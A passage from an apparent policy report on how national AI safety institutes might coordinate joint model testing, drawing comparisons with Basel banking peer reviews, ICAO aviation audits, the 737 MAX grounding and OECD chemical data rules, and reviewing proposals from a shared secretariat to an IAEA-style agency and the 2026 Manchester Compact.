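In 2026 Canada made agreements on AI safety with Australia and South Korea and renewed one with Britain, and Australia made another with Britain. The network ran no joint exercise in that time. The gap in joint testing had already lasted eight months when Australia and Canada published the first of these agreements in March, so the small institutes' work on them is not enough to explain it.

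That agreement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), is modest. It allows the two ministries to exchange information, develop tests and lend each other staff. They promised no money, accepted no legal obligations and did not authorise the sharing of classified information. They gave themselves 180 days to write a joint workplan, a firmer deadline than any the network's founders set.

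Britain and Australia went a little further in May 2026. They plan joint research on measuring and managing risks, and ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that their memorandum provides for staff exchanges. Exchanges may help a new institute more than another meeting would, since an Australian who spends six months with British testers can learn how they set up and check an evaluation. Britain could lose some of an experienced tester's time in return, but it has far more testers to spare.

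The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026 is the most ambitious. According to the Cabinet Office, the two governments will work on standards compatible enough for each to recognise the other's good security practice. They will share more information, sending sensitive reports through the Five Eyes alliance, whose other members are the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also hold regular exchanges on what advanced models can do and how to evaluate them. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

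Some evidence suggests that such partnerships support the network. One aim of the memorandum between Britain and Australia is to support the network's work, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Australian–Canadian agreement grew out of the two countries' research on synthetic content for the network, according to the department's *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*. Britain and Canada had been partners since May 2024, and both took part in the joint exercises of 2025. Two close allies can also share results that neither would show to all ten members.

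The argument that partnerships compete with the network is based more on the staff they need than on recorded events. Each agreement needs officials to run it. In Australia the team that deals with foreign experts also advises agencies at home, and in Canada one office coordinates all the institute's foreign work. The tasks overlap too. According to *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, a government release reprinted in the Agassiz-Harrison Observer, Canada and South Korea also plan to work on evaluation methods and measurement science, which is the network's own subject. If each pair develops its own methods, the members could end up with several sets of tests that don't match. The British–Canadian announcement doesn't mention the network.

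So far the partnerships look more helpful than burdensome, mainly because they have required so little work. That could change if Britain and Canada begin testing models together, because this would occupy the same people who would run a joint exercise. The other members would still benefit if the two countries published their method or offered it for the network's planned guidance on agents. But findings shared through Five Eyes channels will not reach France or Kenya, and Kenya would lose the most because it is the least able to test models itself.

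## How regulators in banking, aviation and chemical safety are held to common rules

National regulators in older fields also answer to their own governments, but they follow rules shared with their foreign counterparts. Bank supervisors grade each other's regulations, aviation authorities submit to audits under a treaty, and chemical regulators accept test data from each other's laboratories. These arrangements began between 1981 and 2012, so there is a record of when governments did and didn't comply.

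### Why regulators cooperate, and when they stop

Slaughter (2004) takes the optimistic view in *A New World Order*. She describes a world in which the main actors are national government institutions rather than whole states, and increasingly dense networks connect these institutions. She quotes Joel Klein, an American antitrust official, on the need for "frontline enforcers" to meet and work on practical problems together. The network of AI institutes, whose engineers read each other's test logs, is close to what she describes.

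Critics usually complain that transnational regulatory networks lack accountability and legitimacy, a criticism that Barr and Miller (2006) discuss for banking in *Global Administrative Law*. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier raised a different objection in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), a summary of his argument that the networks are often ineffective because their regulators are accountable at home.

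He argues that domestic law and politics tie regulators to domestic interests, so they can't simply pursue the best global policy. Most standards burden some countries more than others, which divides the negotiators. Diplomats could settle such a dispute by trading a concession on banking for one on fisheries, but bank regulators can bargain only over banking. In his account, regulators therefore weaken the standard or accept the one that the most powerful states want. After they adopt it, domestic companies press each regulator to apply it loosely, and the network can't stop this.

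Verdier tested the argument on networks in banking, securities and antitrust. Regulators worked well together where their interests converged, as in pursuing securities fraud across developed markets or speeding up reviews of international mergers. Cooperation with offshore financial centres was much harder, because many attract business by regulating less. The capital standard set by the Basel Committee, the network of bank supervisors, raised banks' capital around the world in the early 1990s. Banks then gradually persuaded national regulators to apply the standard more loosely, and the Committee could do almost nothing about it.

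The AI network's record partly fits Verdier's account. Members agreed on a common way to set up and log tests, which puts little burden on any of them. Early access to unreleased models is more contentious because a government may see an advantage in examining them first, and in September 2026 the White House asked two companies to make British testers wait. The American institute's absence from the July 2025 exercise is harder to explain. The tests put no obvious burden on American companies, so there was little conflict of interest to keep the institute from taking part. New priorities at home may have been enough to end its participation, in which case cooperation is even more fragile than Verdier thought.

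Domestic pressure can also push a regulator towards cooperation. *Capital Rules* (Singer, 2004) asks why some financial regulators campaign for international standards while others resist them. It treats the regulator as an agent of the legislature, which will punish it if banks fail and also if strict rules drive business to foreign banks. If national rules can't prevent both, the regulator has a reason to seek an international standard, because foreign banks would then bear the same cost. AI institutes mostly impose no costs on companies, so the governments above them are more likely to have this motive. A government that fears an AI accident, but also fears losing developers to other countries, might want common tests for the same reason.

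*The International Politics of Harmonization* gives more weight to the dominant financial centres, the United States and Britain. It asks whether other countries have their own reasons to copy the leaders' rules, and whether the leaders suffer if they don't. When copying benefits other countries, market incentives may be the main reason the rules spread. Several AI safety institutes adopted Britain's Inspect software without any pressure, presumably because it saved them from writing their own.

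*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends these networks against Verdier's criticism. It argues that holding them to perfect compliance is unfair when states break treaties too. It says that grand bargains such as the Law of the Sea Convention have many signatories but are slow and often inactive. It also argues that coordination is valuable in itself, and that specialists may spot chances for it that diplomats at a summit would miss.

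This is a good answer to anyone who would abolish the networks, but the defender also concedes that they "do not work when we would most like them to work". In the financial crisis, the Basel Committee was nearly silent and the G20 heads of government took over. Zaring (2009), in *What Makes Networks Effective*, adds that scholars disagree about what success means, with some looking for power or control and others for effectiveness. He compares five networks that all include the American securities regulator, so that fewer differences between agencies affect the comparison.

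### Officials with two masters

Some of the most detailed figures on whom national agencies listen to come from Norway, whose agencies apply most EU law on the internal market and border control even though the country isn't an EU member. *National Agencies in the European Administrative Space* (Egeberg and Trondal, 2009) uses a 2006 online survey of civil servants in professional posts. The survey went to all those with at least a year in office in the 18 ministries, and to a random third of those in 51 agencies. Replies came from 1,848 people in the ministries (67%) and 1,452 in the agencies (59%).

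Egeberg and Trondal then kept only the officials who knew that agencies in their field applied EU law, 553 in ministries and 594 in agencies. These officials rated how much various bodies influenced the way an agency applied that law. The table gives the share who called each body very or fairly important. The EFTA Surveillance Authority checks Norway's compliance, much as the European Commission checks EU members' compliance.

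| Body | Agency officials | Ministry officials |
|---|---|---|
| Parent ministry | 67% | 70% |
| The agency itself | 66% | 64% |
| European Commission | 43% | 47% |
| EFTA Surveillance Authority | 36% | 58% |
| Similar agencies in other countries | 32% | 19% |
| EU-level agencies | 23% | 19% |

Officials could rate several bodies as important, and those who rated the ministry highly also tended to rate the Commission highly. Egeberg and Trondal conclude that the agencies answer to several bodies at once. Officials still rated the ministry highest among the outside bodies, even though their agencies were applying binding law and a European authority was monitoring them.

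The ministry mattered more when the subject was contentious. Among agency officials who reported little political disagreement and whose ministry had no unit doing similar work, 62% called the ministry important. Among those who reported disagreement and whose ministry had such a unit, 90% did. These groups were small, with about 55 and 87 people. Disagreement was not rare, since 45% of ministry officials said ministers had sometimes or often disliked how an agency applied EU law.

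The survey measures officials' beliefs rather than their agencies' actions, and it covers one country twenty years ago. It is still relevant to AI institutes because their network has no equivalent of EU law or the Commission. The network can rely only on the influence of similar agencies abroad, which about a third of the Norwegian agency officials considered important. If the same pattern holds for AI institutes, ministers will take a closer interest in joint testing as AI becomes more controversial, and foreign colleagues will have less influence.

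Members of a network also differ in how fully they adopt its common decisions. Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) identified five patterns of adoption, from full to partial and selective, in the network of European securities regulators, one of the most formal of its kind.

### Banking: grades from other regulators

The Basel Committee sets minimum standards on matters such as capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The standards have no legal force until members write them into their own rules. The members come from 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025).

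The Basel Committee began monitoring its members three years after Verdier wrote that such networks could not do so. Under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, regulators from other countries examine a member's rules and publish a grade. The current procedure, set out in the *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), takes about a year.

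1. The member assesses its own rules and agrees on the scope and timetable with the head of the assessment team.
2. Experts from other members compare the rules with the Basel standards line by line. A second expert checks each finding, to weed out differences that are only a matter of wording.
3. The team estimates how much each gap matters, where possible from the figures of a sample of banks. The sample normally holds at least 60% of the relevant banking assets.
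4. The member can correct its rules until a cut-off date, about three months before publication.
5. The team grades each part of the rules and then the whole. The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant and non-compliant.
6. A separate team reviews the draft, and the Committee approves and publishes the report.

Several rules make it hard for a government to suppress a bad result. The member can comment on the draft and have its views published, but it can't negotiate the findings. If the Committee fails to reach consensus, a footnote records the dissenting views. Stricter rules in one area don't make up for a gap in another, and the overall grade should normally be no more than one notch above the lowest partial grade. A member that hasn't published all its final rules by a set date automatically receives the lowest grade until it does.

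In the first round of assessments, the Committee found more than 1,000 deviations from the standards, and members corrected most of them during the assessments, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication. This is the best evidence that the prospect of publication leads members to fix their rules, because the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The corrections may well have been the easy ones, though, such as rewording a loose rule, which a regulator can do without upsetting anyone. Closing a gap that saves large banks a lot of capital would meet opposition.

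The largest members kept some of those gaps. The 2014 report on the EU in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* series rated eight of 14 parts of the rules compliant and four largely compliant. It gave a lower grade to the part on banks' use of their own models to calculate credit risk, which is very valuable to banks. The Committee rated seven of 13 parts of the US rules compliant, four largely compliant and two "materially non-compliant", then its name for the second-lowest grade. Overall, it rated the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant, while it rated every other member reviewed by then compliant. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out that the EU often claimed to champion global financial standards.

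Later grades on narrower standards were better. The United States was graded largely compliant in 2023 with the standards on stable funding and on large exposures to single borrowers, according to Risk & Compliance. The Basel Committee announced the same grade for Britain on both standards in December 2025. American banks are already disputing how the next grade will be decided, which suggests that it matters to them. In the ABA Banking Journal, the industry argues that stricter American requirements should count in the country's favour and that small deviations from the text shouldn't decide the outcome.

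Members were willing to correct details, but many have been late in adopting the rules. The final set of reforms after the financial crisis was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, with up to five more years for some elements. By 30 September 2026, three-quarters of members had published all the rules and 47% had put them fully into force, according to the Basel Committee. About 85% were applying the revised rules on credit risk, but only a little over 40% were applying those on market risk, which affect the trading business of large international banks. Most of the rest have said they will finish by April 2027. The Committee doesn't expect to publish its assessments of the American and EU rules on risk-weighted assets, the core of the reforms, until the second quarter of 2029.

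No treaty requires members to do any of this. Publication clearly helps, and the Committee also reports members' progress to the G20 leaders, who can overrule the regulators. Its tenth such report was *Implementation of Basel standards*. Market access probably helps too, since a bank from a country with weak rules may face more questions from foreign supervisors and investors. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because governments had just been through a banking crisis and wanted stricter rules anyway.

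AI testing lacks most of these conditions. Assessors can grade a Basel member's banking rules because they have a detailed text to compare them with. The AI network's July 2026 guidance leaves many questions open, and no member has promised to adopt it. An institute that ignored it would lose little beyond the respect of other members. Almost every Basel member also has large banks of its own and a reason to care how other countries regulate theirs, whereas most members of the AI network have no leading AI developer.

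The network could still copy the easiest part of the Basel procedure by publishing a list of which members follow the guidance in their own tests, as the Basel Committee did for adoption dates using members' own reports. The list would embarrass an institute only if someone it answers to cared about it.

### Aviation: audits under a treaty

Aviation's common rules start from a binding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. Each state must recognise another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if the other state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. For decades, nobody systematically checked whether national authorities did what their governments had promised.

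The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began compulsory audits of national aviation authorities, not individual airlines, in 1999. Its auditors ask several hundred standard questions about eight areas, including legislation, pilot licensing, airworthiness, air traffic services and accident investigation. For example, they ask whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors and whether it follows up the faults its inspectors find. The auditors ask for documents as proof and mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

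A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO publishes the scores by country and area on its website. The method is simple enough for a minister or journalist to understand, but every question counts the same, so a missing manual can lower the score as much as a shortage of inspectors. A high score shows that an authority is well organised, but it doesn't show that flying in that country is safe.

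ICAO therefore has a separate warning for urgent cases, called a "significant safety concern", which it declares when an authority lets airlines or others operate without meeting the minimum requirements and doesn't fix the problem quickly. ICAO can't ground anyone, but other governments can act on its findings.

In 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights after an audit of Thailand by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO published a warning about the country that June. In December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Thailand's rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand replaced its aviation authority and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

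The treaty gave ICAO its standing and publication made the problem visible, but lost business probably did most to make the Thai government act, because Thailand depends on tourism and suffers when other countries turn its airlines away. The threat of lost business also helps aviation authorities make their case to the governments they answer to. The head of an authority who needs more inspectors can tell the finance minister what happened to Thailand.

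The head of an AI institute cannot make this argument, because no country bars a model on the grounds that its developer's home government tests badly, and people can use a model over the internet without it crossing a border. Methods for testing AI are also less settled. ICAO's auditors can check whether an authority inspects an airline as often as the rules require, while evaluators of AI agents still disagree with their own automated graders on a large share of tasks. Auditing how an institute is organised would be easier. Auditors could check, for example, whether it keeps full logs or whether its evaluators recently worked for the developer they are testing.

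Making large passenger jets resembles AI more closely than running airlines does. There are many airlines, but Boeing and Airbus dominate jet manufacturing. The rest of the world has traditionally relied on each manufacturer's home regulator, but that reliance broke down in March 2019.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and other authorities relied largely on the FAA's work in accepting it. The FAA had delegated many of its checks to Boeing employees. New software on the aircraft could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

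China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft the next day, while the FAA continued to call it airworthy. On 12 March Britain, Singapore, Australia and the EU's aviation safety agency, among others, suspended flights. That evening the FAA repeated that it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft on 13 March, citing new satellite data that suggested similarities between the two crashes. The United States followed a few hours later, making the FAA, whose lead other regulators normally followed, the last major regulator to act.

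Most of these authorities grounded the aircraft before they had firm evidence of a common cause, and American officials could fairly say they were waiting for data. Later investigations supported the groundings. An international panel convened by the FAA, with experts from nine other authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not been fully aware of how the new software worked.

Other regulators did not immediately go back to relying on the FAA's judgment. The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, but the European agency did its own review and waited until January 2021, when it added further conditions. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023, though trade tensions with the United States may have contributed to that delay.

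The episode also complicates Verdier's argument. National regulators answered to frightened passengers and ministers at home, which made them act sooner than the lead regulator. That accountability weakened international uniformity but improved safety. The FAA also had to answer for its judgement to foreign regulators, who had no authority over it but could close their airspace.

The foreign authorities could do this because they had the legal power to stop the aircraft, and because Boeing had to satisfy them to sell in their markets. Most AI institutes have neither advantage. If Canada or Japan came to distrust an American test of a new model, their institutes could not order the developer to withdraw the model or hand over its internal records. The European AI Office is the only member with comparable powers. Ordering a withdrawal after release would also work badly for open models, because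 nobody can recall every downloaded copy.

### Chemicals: one test for many countries

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in ten countries may have to show each country's regulator that the pesticide won't poison people, fish or bees. Without an agreement, each regulator could demand its own tests. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a binding decision called Mutual Acceptance of Data. Members must accept safety data produced in another member country if the laboratory used the OECD's test guidelines and followed its principles of good laboratory practice.

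The test guidelines specify the experiment, such as how many animals to use, which doses to give them and what to measure. Good laboratory practice covers the organisation and records of a study. The laboratory must name a responsible study director, follow a written plan, keep the raw data and let a separate quality unit check the work. Such rules came after American investigators found in the 1970s that a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had falsified many of its safety studies.

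Each government inspects its own laboratories, so the arrangement depends on trust between inspectorates. To maintain that trust, inspectors from other member countries periodically visit each national programme and evaluate how its staff carry out an inspection. Countries outside the OECD can join after a similar evaluation, as India, South Africa, Singapore and others have done.

Members accept only the data, so two regulators can read the same rat study and disagree on whether to permit the chemical, because one puts more weight on the risk to farm workers or has stricter laws. This probably made the arrangement easier to agree to, since no minister had to hand a decision to a foreign government.

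The OECD estimated in 2019 that the arrangement and its related work save governments and industry about €309 million a year after running costs. Most of the saving comes from companies not having to repeat tests, which also spares many laboratory animals. The figure depends on how many tests regulators would otherwise have demanded twice, which nobody can observe, and the OECD has an interest in a high estimate. Even half that saving would be a good return for a small programme.

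Uniform rules have drawbacks. Compliance with good laboratory practice shows that a laboratory recorded a study properly, but it doesn't show that the study addressed the right question. Academic scientists have complained that regulators give too little weight to university research that doesn't follow the rules, even when it uses more sensitive methods. Guidelines also take years to change, which is tolerable for a test of skin irritation, but a guideline for AI agents could be out of date before the members approved it.

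The OECD decision is legally binding, but it has probably kept working more because companies and laboratories benefit from it. Manufacturers want to pay for each test only once. Laboratories in a country that stays out struggle to sell their services abroad, because regulators elsewhere can refuse their data. This gives governments a strong reason to pay for inspectors whom their foreign counterparts will trust.

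The commercial reason for common rules is weaker in AI. Only a few developers make the most advanced models. Most institutes test these models at public expense and only with the developer's consent, so a developer can often decline a second test. This reason would become stronger if several governments made tests compulsory, because developers would then have to pay for duplicate tests.

AI test results also cannot yet be reliably reproduced by others. In the network's 2024 pilot, three institutes needed each other's code and logs to explain why their scores on the same maths test differed. Chemical regulators would not accept foreign data that was this hard to reproduce. Rules on what a tester must record and keep, like those of good laboratory practice, would therefore be useful even before governments agree on which tests to run.

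## Proposals for tying national institutes to shared testing goals

Some proposals would help the institutes organise their joint work, and others would require governments to give up some control over it. They range from a better division of tasks, which the heads of the institutes could largely agree among themselves, to an international agency founded by treaty. Most would change at least one of the five channels through which a government steers its institute: money, appointments, mandate, permission to share findings and authority to make promises abroad.

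### A division of labour and a secretariat

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, appeared shortly before the network's first meeting. CSIS advised the members to finish a few projects instead of starting many, and to meet perhaps every six months. CSIS also proposed that they divide the work according to their strengths. The American, British and Singaporean institutes might carry more of it at first, while members such as Kenya and Australia made specialised contributions. Members that put in more money, time and expertise would get more say.

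Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives an example of how institutes could divide the work. One might study the inner workings of models while another tested whether models help people acquire dangerous biological skills. This division would mainly affect the institutes' mandates, because each government would have to keep its institute on its speciality for years.

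The drawback is that every member would then depend on the others. CSIS expected the United States and Britain to lead the network, but within eight months the American institute was absent from a joint exercise. If it had been the only one testing for biological risks, the others would have had to build a team from scratch. Giving each subject to two institutes would be safer but would save less. CSIS thought it was too early to assign fixed roles. It was right to wait, since Australia went on to run models in both 2025 exercises.

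Belfield proposed a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits, where each host government supplies its own staff. It would continue the work between summits and check whether companies had kept their promises. CSIS did not propose a permanent secretariat, but the network could use something similar. Britain now coordinates the network with staff who answer to British ministers. A small office with its own budget and a head chosen by all the members would put at least a few posts outside one government's control.

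Such an office could remind a government that its institute had missed a test, but couldn't make the institute take part. Even a reminder would require a timetable, and the members have never published one. They could agree on one now, without new staff.

### A common fund

France's national AI commission recommended pooling far more money than the network needs. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who organised the 2025 Paris summit, called for a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest. She also wanted a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing.

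The most useful part for the network would be the computing. A common fund could buy the computers that Kenya probably lacked in the joint exercises, without drawing on Kenya's own budget. A levy on the institutes themselves would raise little. On the Associated Press's figures, 1% of the British and American budgets would be about $900,000 a year, and Britain would pay nearly nine-tenths of it.

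Donors usually want to decide how their money is spent. Under CSIS's rule that influence should follow contributions, Kenya would receive the computers and have the least say over what to test on them. Equal votes would give Kenya an equal say but might put off the largest donors. A fund would also do nothing about members that had money but ran no models, like Canada in 2025.

### Institutes founded by law

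American technology companies asked Congress in July and October 2024 to give the US institute a basis in law. According to CSIS, the signatories of the October letter included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They argued that a law and steady funding would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role in AI safety. In the July letter, companies also said the institute could help smaller firms unable to test models thoroughly themselves.

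Committees in both chambers approved bills on the institute that year, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Lutnick could therefore rewrite the institute's mandate a few months later on his own authority. Any bill still pending when the next Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The new bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

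Britain has made no more progress. Kyle's plan for an arm's-length body did not lead to a law, and in November 2026 Burnham proposed a Cabinet committee and an international compact to MPs, but no statute for the institute.

A statute would protect an institute's mandate from a new minister, but it would help the network only if legislators wrote joint work into the law. They could list joint testing among the institute's duties, allow the institute to share findings with named foreign partners and give its head a fixed term. The American companies asked for none of these provisions in the passages CSIS quotes. They were interested in voluntary standards and American leadership, and a law limited to those aims would have let the commerce secretary decide whether to do joint tests.

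Legislators might also write the wrong mandate into law. If Congress had copied Lutnick's six points into a statute, the duty to resist foreign regulation would remain in force after he and the president left office. A milder risk is that a law leaves gaps, which is why ITIF wanted South Korea's law amended.

### Reviewing and recognising each other's tests

CSIS proposes that influence follow contributions, which someone would have to measure. The network could publish peer reviews, as bank supervisors do when they grade each other's rules. Each institute might report once a year which joint tests it ran, which common guidance it followed at home and which findings it shared. Staff from two other institutes would check a sample of its logs and publish their conclusions.

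Peer review would leave all five channels in government hands. It would work by embarrassing the people who control them, and some of them are hard to embarrass. An American administration that objects to foreign rules, for example, might not mind a poor grade. Grades could also be unfair, since Kenya could get a poor one for having no computers. Reviewers could make them fairer by recording why a member had missed a test, such as a lack of money, a developer's refusal or a superior's decision. That record would be valuable evidence about reporting lines, although an institute's head may not be free to supply it.

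Mutual recognition would go further, because a government would accept another institute's result instead of repeating the test. CSIS argues that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often too expensive. Common definitions would let governments set different limits on the same scale, as they do for cars. Belfield writes that a common standard might emerge if the institutes agreed on the steps for testing a particular risk and each government then wrote those steps into its own rules.

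Only a government can commit to accepting a foreign institute's results, and it is too early to do so. If the three teams in the 2024 pilot had accepted each other's results, nobody would have looked for the cause of their different scores. A developer could also take its model to the most lenient institute, and other countries would rely on the result, much as aviation authorities relied on one regulator's approval of the 737 MAX. Recognising each other's record-keeping first would be less risky, and would be enough to let a second institute check a result it doubted.

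### Shared access to unreleased models

An institute can't check another country's test results on an unreleased model without access to the model. Under a standing agreement, a developer would promise several institutes access to every major model instead of negotiating with each institute separately. Belfield thinks companies would welcome some coordination, because they don't want to provide the same information repeatedly or wait through many rounds of similar tests.

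The details of an agreement would matter more than the principle. It would have to name the institutes and say how long before release they get the model, whether they receive a version with weaker safeguards, and who may see the transcripts. Belfield mentions other material that institutes will want to exchange securely, such as a company's planned date for starting to train a model, or a collection of dangerous answers to test questions. CSIS warned in 2024 that the law may prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models, and advised them to start with easier projects.

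Developers and governments reasonably object that each extra institute adds people who could leak a dangerous method or have their passwords stolen. Remote access reduces the risk because the model stays on the developer's computers, but the transcripts still leave them. Members could begin with two or three institutes that meet an agreed security standard, although this would probably exclude Kenya and other small members.

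The American government is the harder problem, because a standing agreement would change an institute's permission to share but would not stop the White House from asking a developer to withhold a model, as it did in September 2026. A useful clause would require the developer to tell all the institutes promptly, in writing, when a government had asked for a delay, so that UK AISI would at least know what it was missing and why.

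### An agency with inspectors

Belfield's most ambitious proposal for testing is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would set safety standards for the most advanced models and check compliance. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, so that countries without large developers would have a reason to join. He expects it to grow in five phases.

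1. National institutes evaluate a generation of advanced models and gather evidence about the risks.
2. The network sets up secure ways to share data and test together.
3. Governments agree on risk thresholds and common safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency begins monitoring, first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised and with the findings of independent testers.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, for example to check randomly chosen chips for tampering with their monitoring features.

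The network has done part of the second phase. The third and fourth depend on governments, and the fifth depends on technology that still needs research, such as ways to verify what a chip is doing without revealing the computation.

Belfield answers three criticisms of the comparison with nuclear energy. One is that governments don't agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957. He replies that the main governments agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will provide better evidence. Events since then only partly support him. Many leaders have become more worried, but the American government has concluded that worry doesn't justify a new body.

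The critics also say that software is intangible, whereas inspectors can count and weigh uranium. Belfield points out that training a leading model takes enormous physical resources. If the trend continues, a training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of today's advanced chips and five gigawatts of power. This is a good answer for training, but inspectors at a data centre could not recall a model after someone had stolen it or published it for anyone to download.

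The last criticism is that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield says that, by most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at agreeing on safeguards and detecting breaches. But it did not stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors and building nuclear weapons.

Belfield also warns that AI developers might lobby against inspections to protect their trade secrets, as drug companies did in the 1990s over the Biological Weapons Convention. He expects rivalry and fear of espionage to keep China out, leaving an agency of American allies. He thought monitoring would be a light burden because companies release a new generation only every year or two, but in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released several advanced models within weeks of each other.

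To make countries comply, he would add a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to export the most advanced AI chips to any country that broke the agency's rules. This could work on countries that import chips, because production depends on a few states, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would put little pressure on the United States, where most of the developers that need inspecting are based.

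A 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues, which Belfield discusses, would affect national institutes more directly than Belfield's own. Their international organisation would certify countries, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities, while Belfield's would inspect companies and data centres. To certify a country, inspectors would have to check whether its testers are competent and free to report what they find. Either proposal would require governments to give up some authority to an outside body, so it would change the authority to commit more than any other proposal.

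### The call at the United Nations

The idea of an agency gained political support in September 2026. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal on the 21st, during the gathering for the UN General Assembly, signed by 22 leaders, including themselves. Støre compared the institution he had in mind with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

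*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified outside evaluators. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available in every region. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

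UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal and urged scientists from safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). But the appeal isn't binding, names no thresholds and creates no agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch.

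The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing, but only governments can require it. The European Commission, whose president signed, can already order evaluations of models on the EU market. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, which all belong to the network, also signed. These leaders could tell their officials to run or support another joint exercise without waiting for the UN.

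The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wants Europe and the United States to enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would probably change companies' behaviour faster than an appeal for a global agreement, but it would do less for shared testing, because a prosecutor acts after the harm and has no reason to show the evidence to a foreign institute.

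### The Manchester compact

Burnham did not sign the appeal at its launch. In a speech at the UN the next day, he promised that the G20 would work on global standards under Britain's presidency, to ensure "the transparency and access we need", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. The G20 formed small working groups, and each country put the agreed principles into effect itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). This method has limits, since many countries were years late in applying the banking rules that followed.

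By 30 November the plan was called the "Manchester Compact". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists its four principles as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how well companies manage risks, and public benefit. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on the compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He also conceded that the world couldn't wait until then to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026).

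The principle of independent assessment, or verification, matters most to the institutes, but it is still vague. The assessors could be national institutes, private auditors or academics, and they might test models or only read a company's safety plan. Politico's sources, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, describe a first stage of technical standards that companies would largely supervise themselves, followed by a harder negotiation over a formal agreement. Such standards would not provide independent verification unless someone outside the company could see the model and the logs.

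The G20 also has different members from the network. It consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and accounts for 85% of the world's economic output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). China belongs to it but not to the network. Singapore, which led all three joint exercises, is not a G20 member, and Kenya is represented only through the African Union. The G20's leaders can make commitments that institutes can't, but they would need to bring in the people who have run the tests.

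Politico's account raises several doubts about the plan. Burnham's team reportedly worked on the four principles over the weekend before he presented them. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they needed a great deal more work. Andrew Strait, who led a team at UK AISI until August, thought fully developed standards would take years. An anonymous source said Burnham had asked the institute for a letter setting out its strongest concerns, to coincide with his appearance before MPs. If so, the institute issued its warning at his request, and other members may want a say in any standards it drafts for the same campaign.

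Middle powers could get round a deadlock by forming what The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) calls a regulatory "coalition of the willing" and agreeing on common tests without American or Chinese consent. They could run these tests on models already on sale, but would still depend on American companies for access to models that are not.

### Why the United States objects

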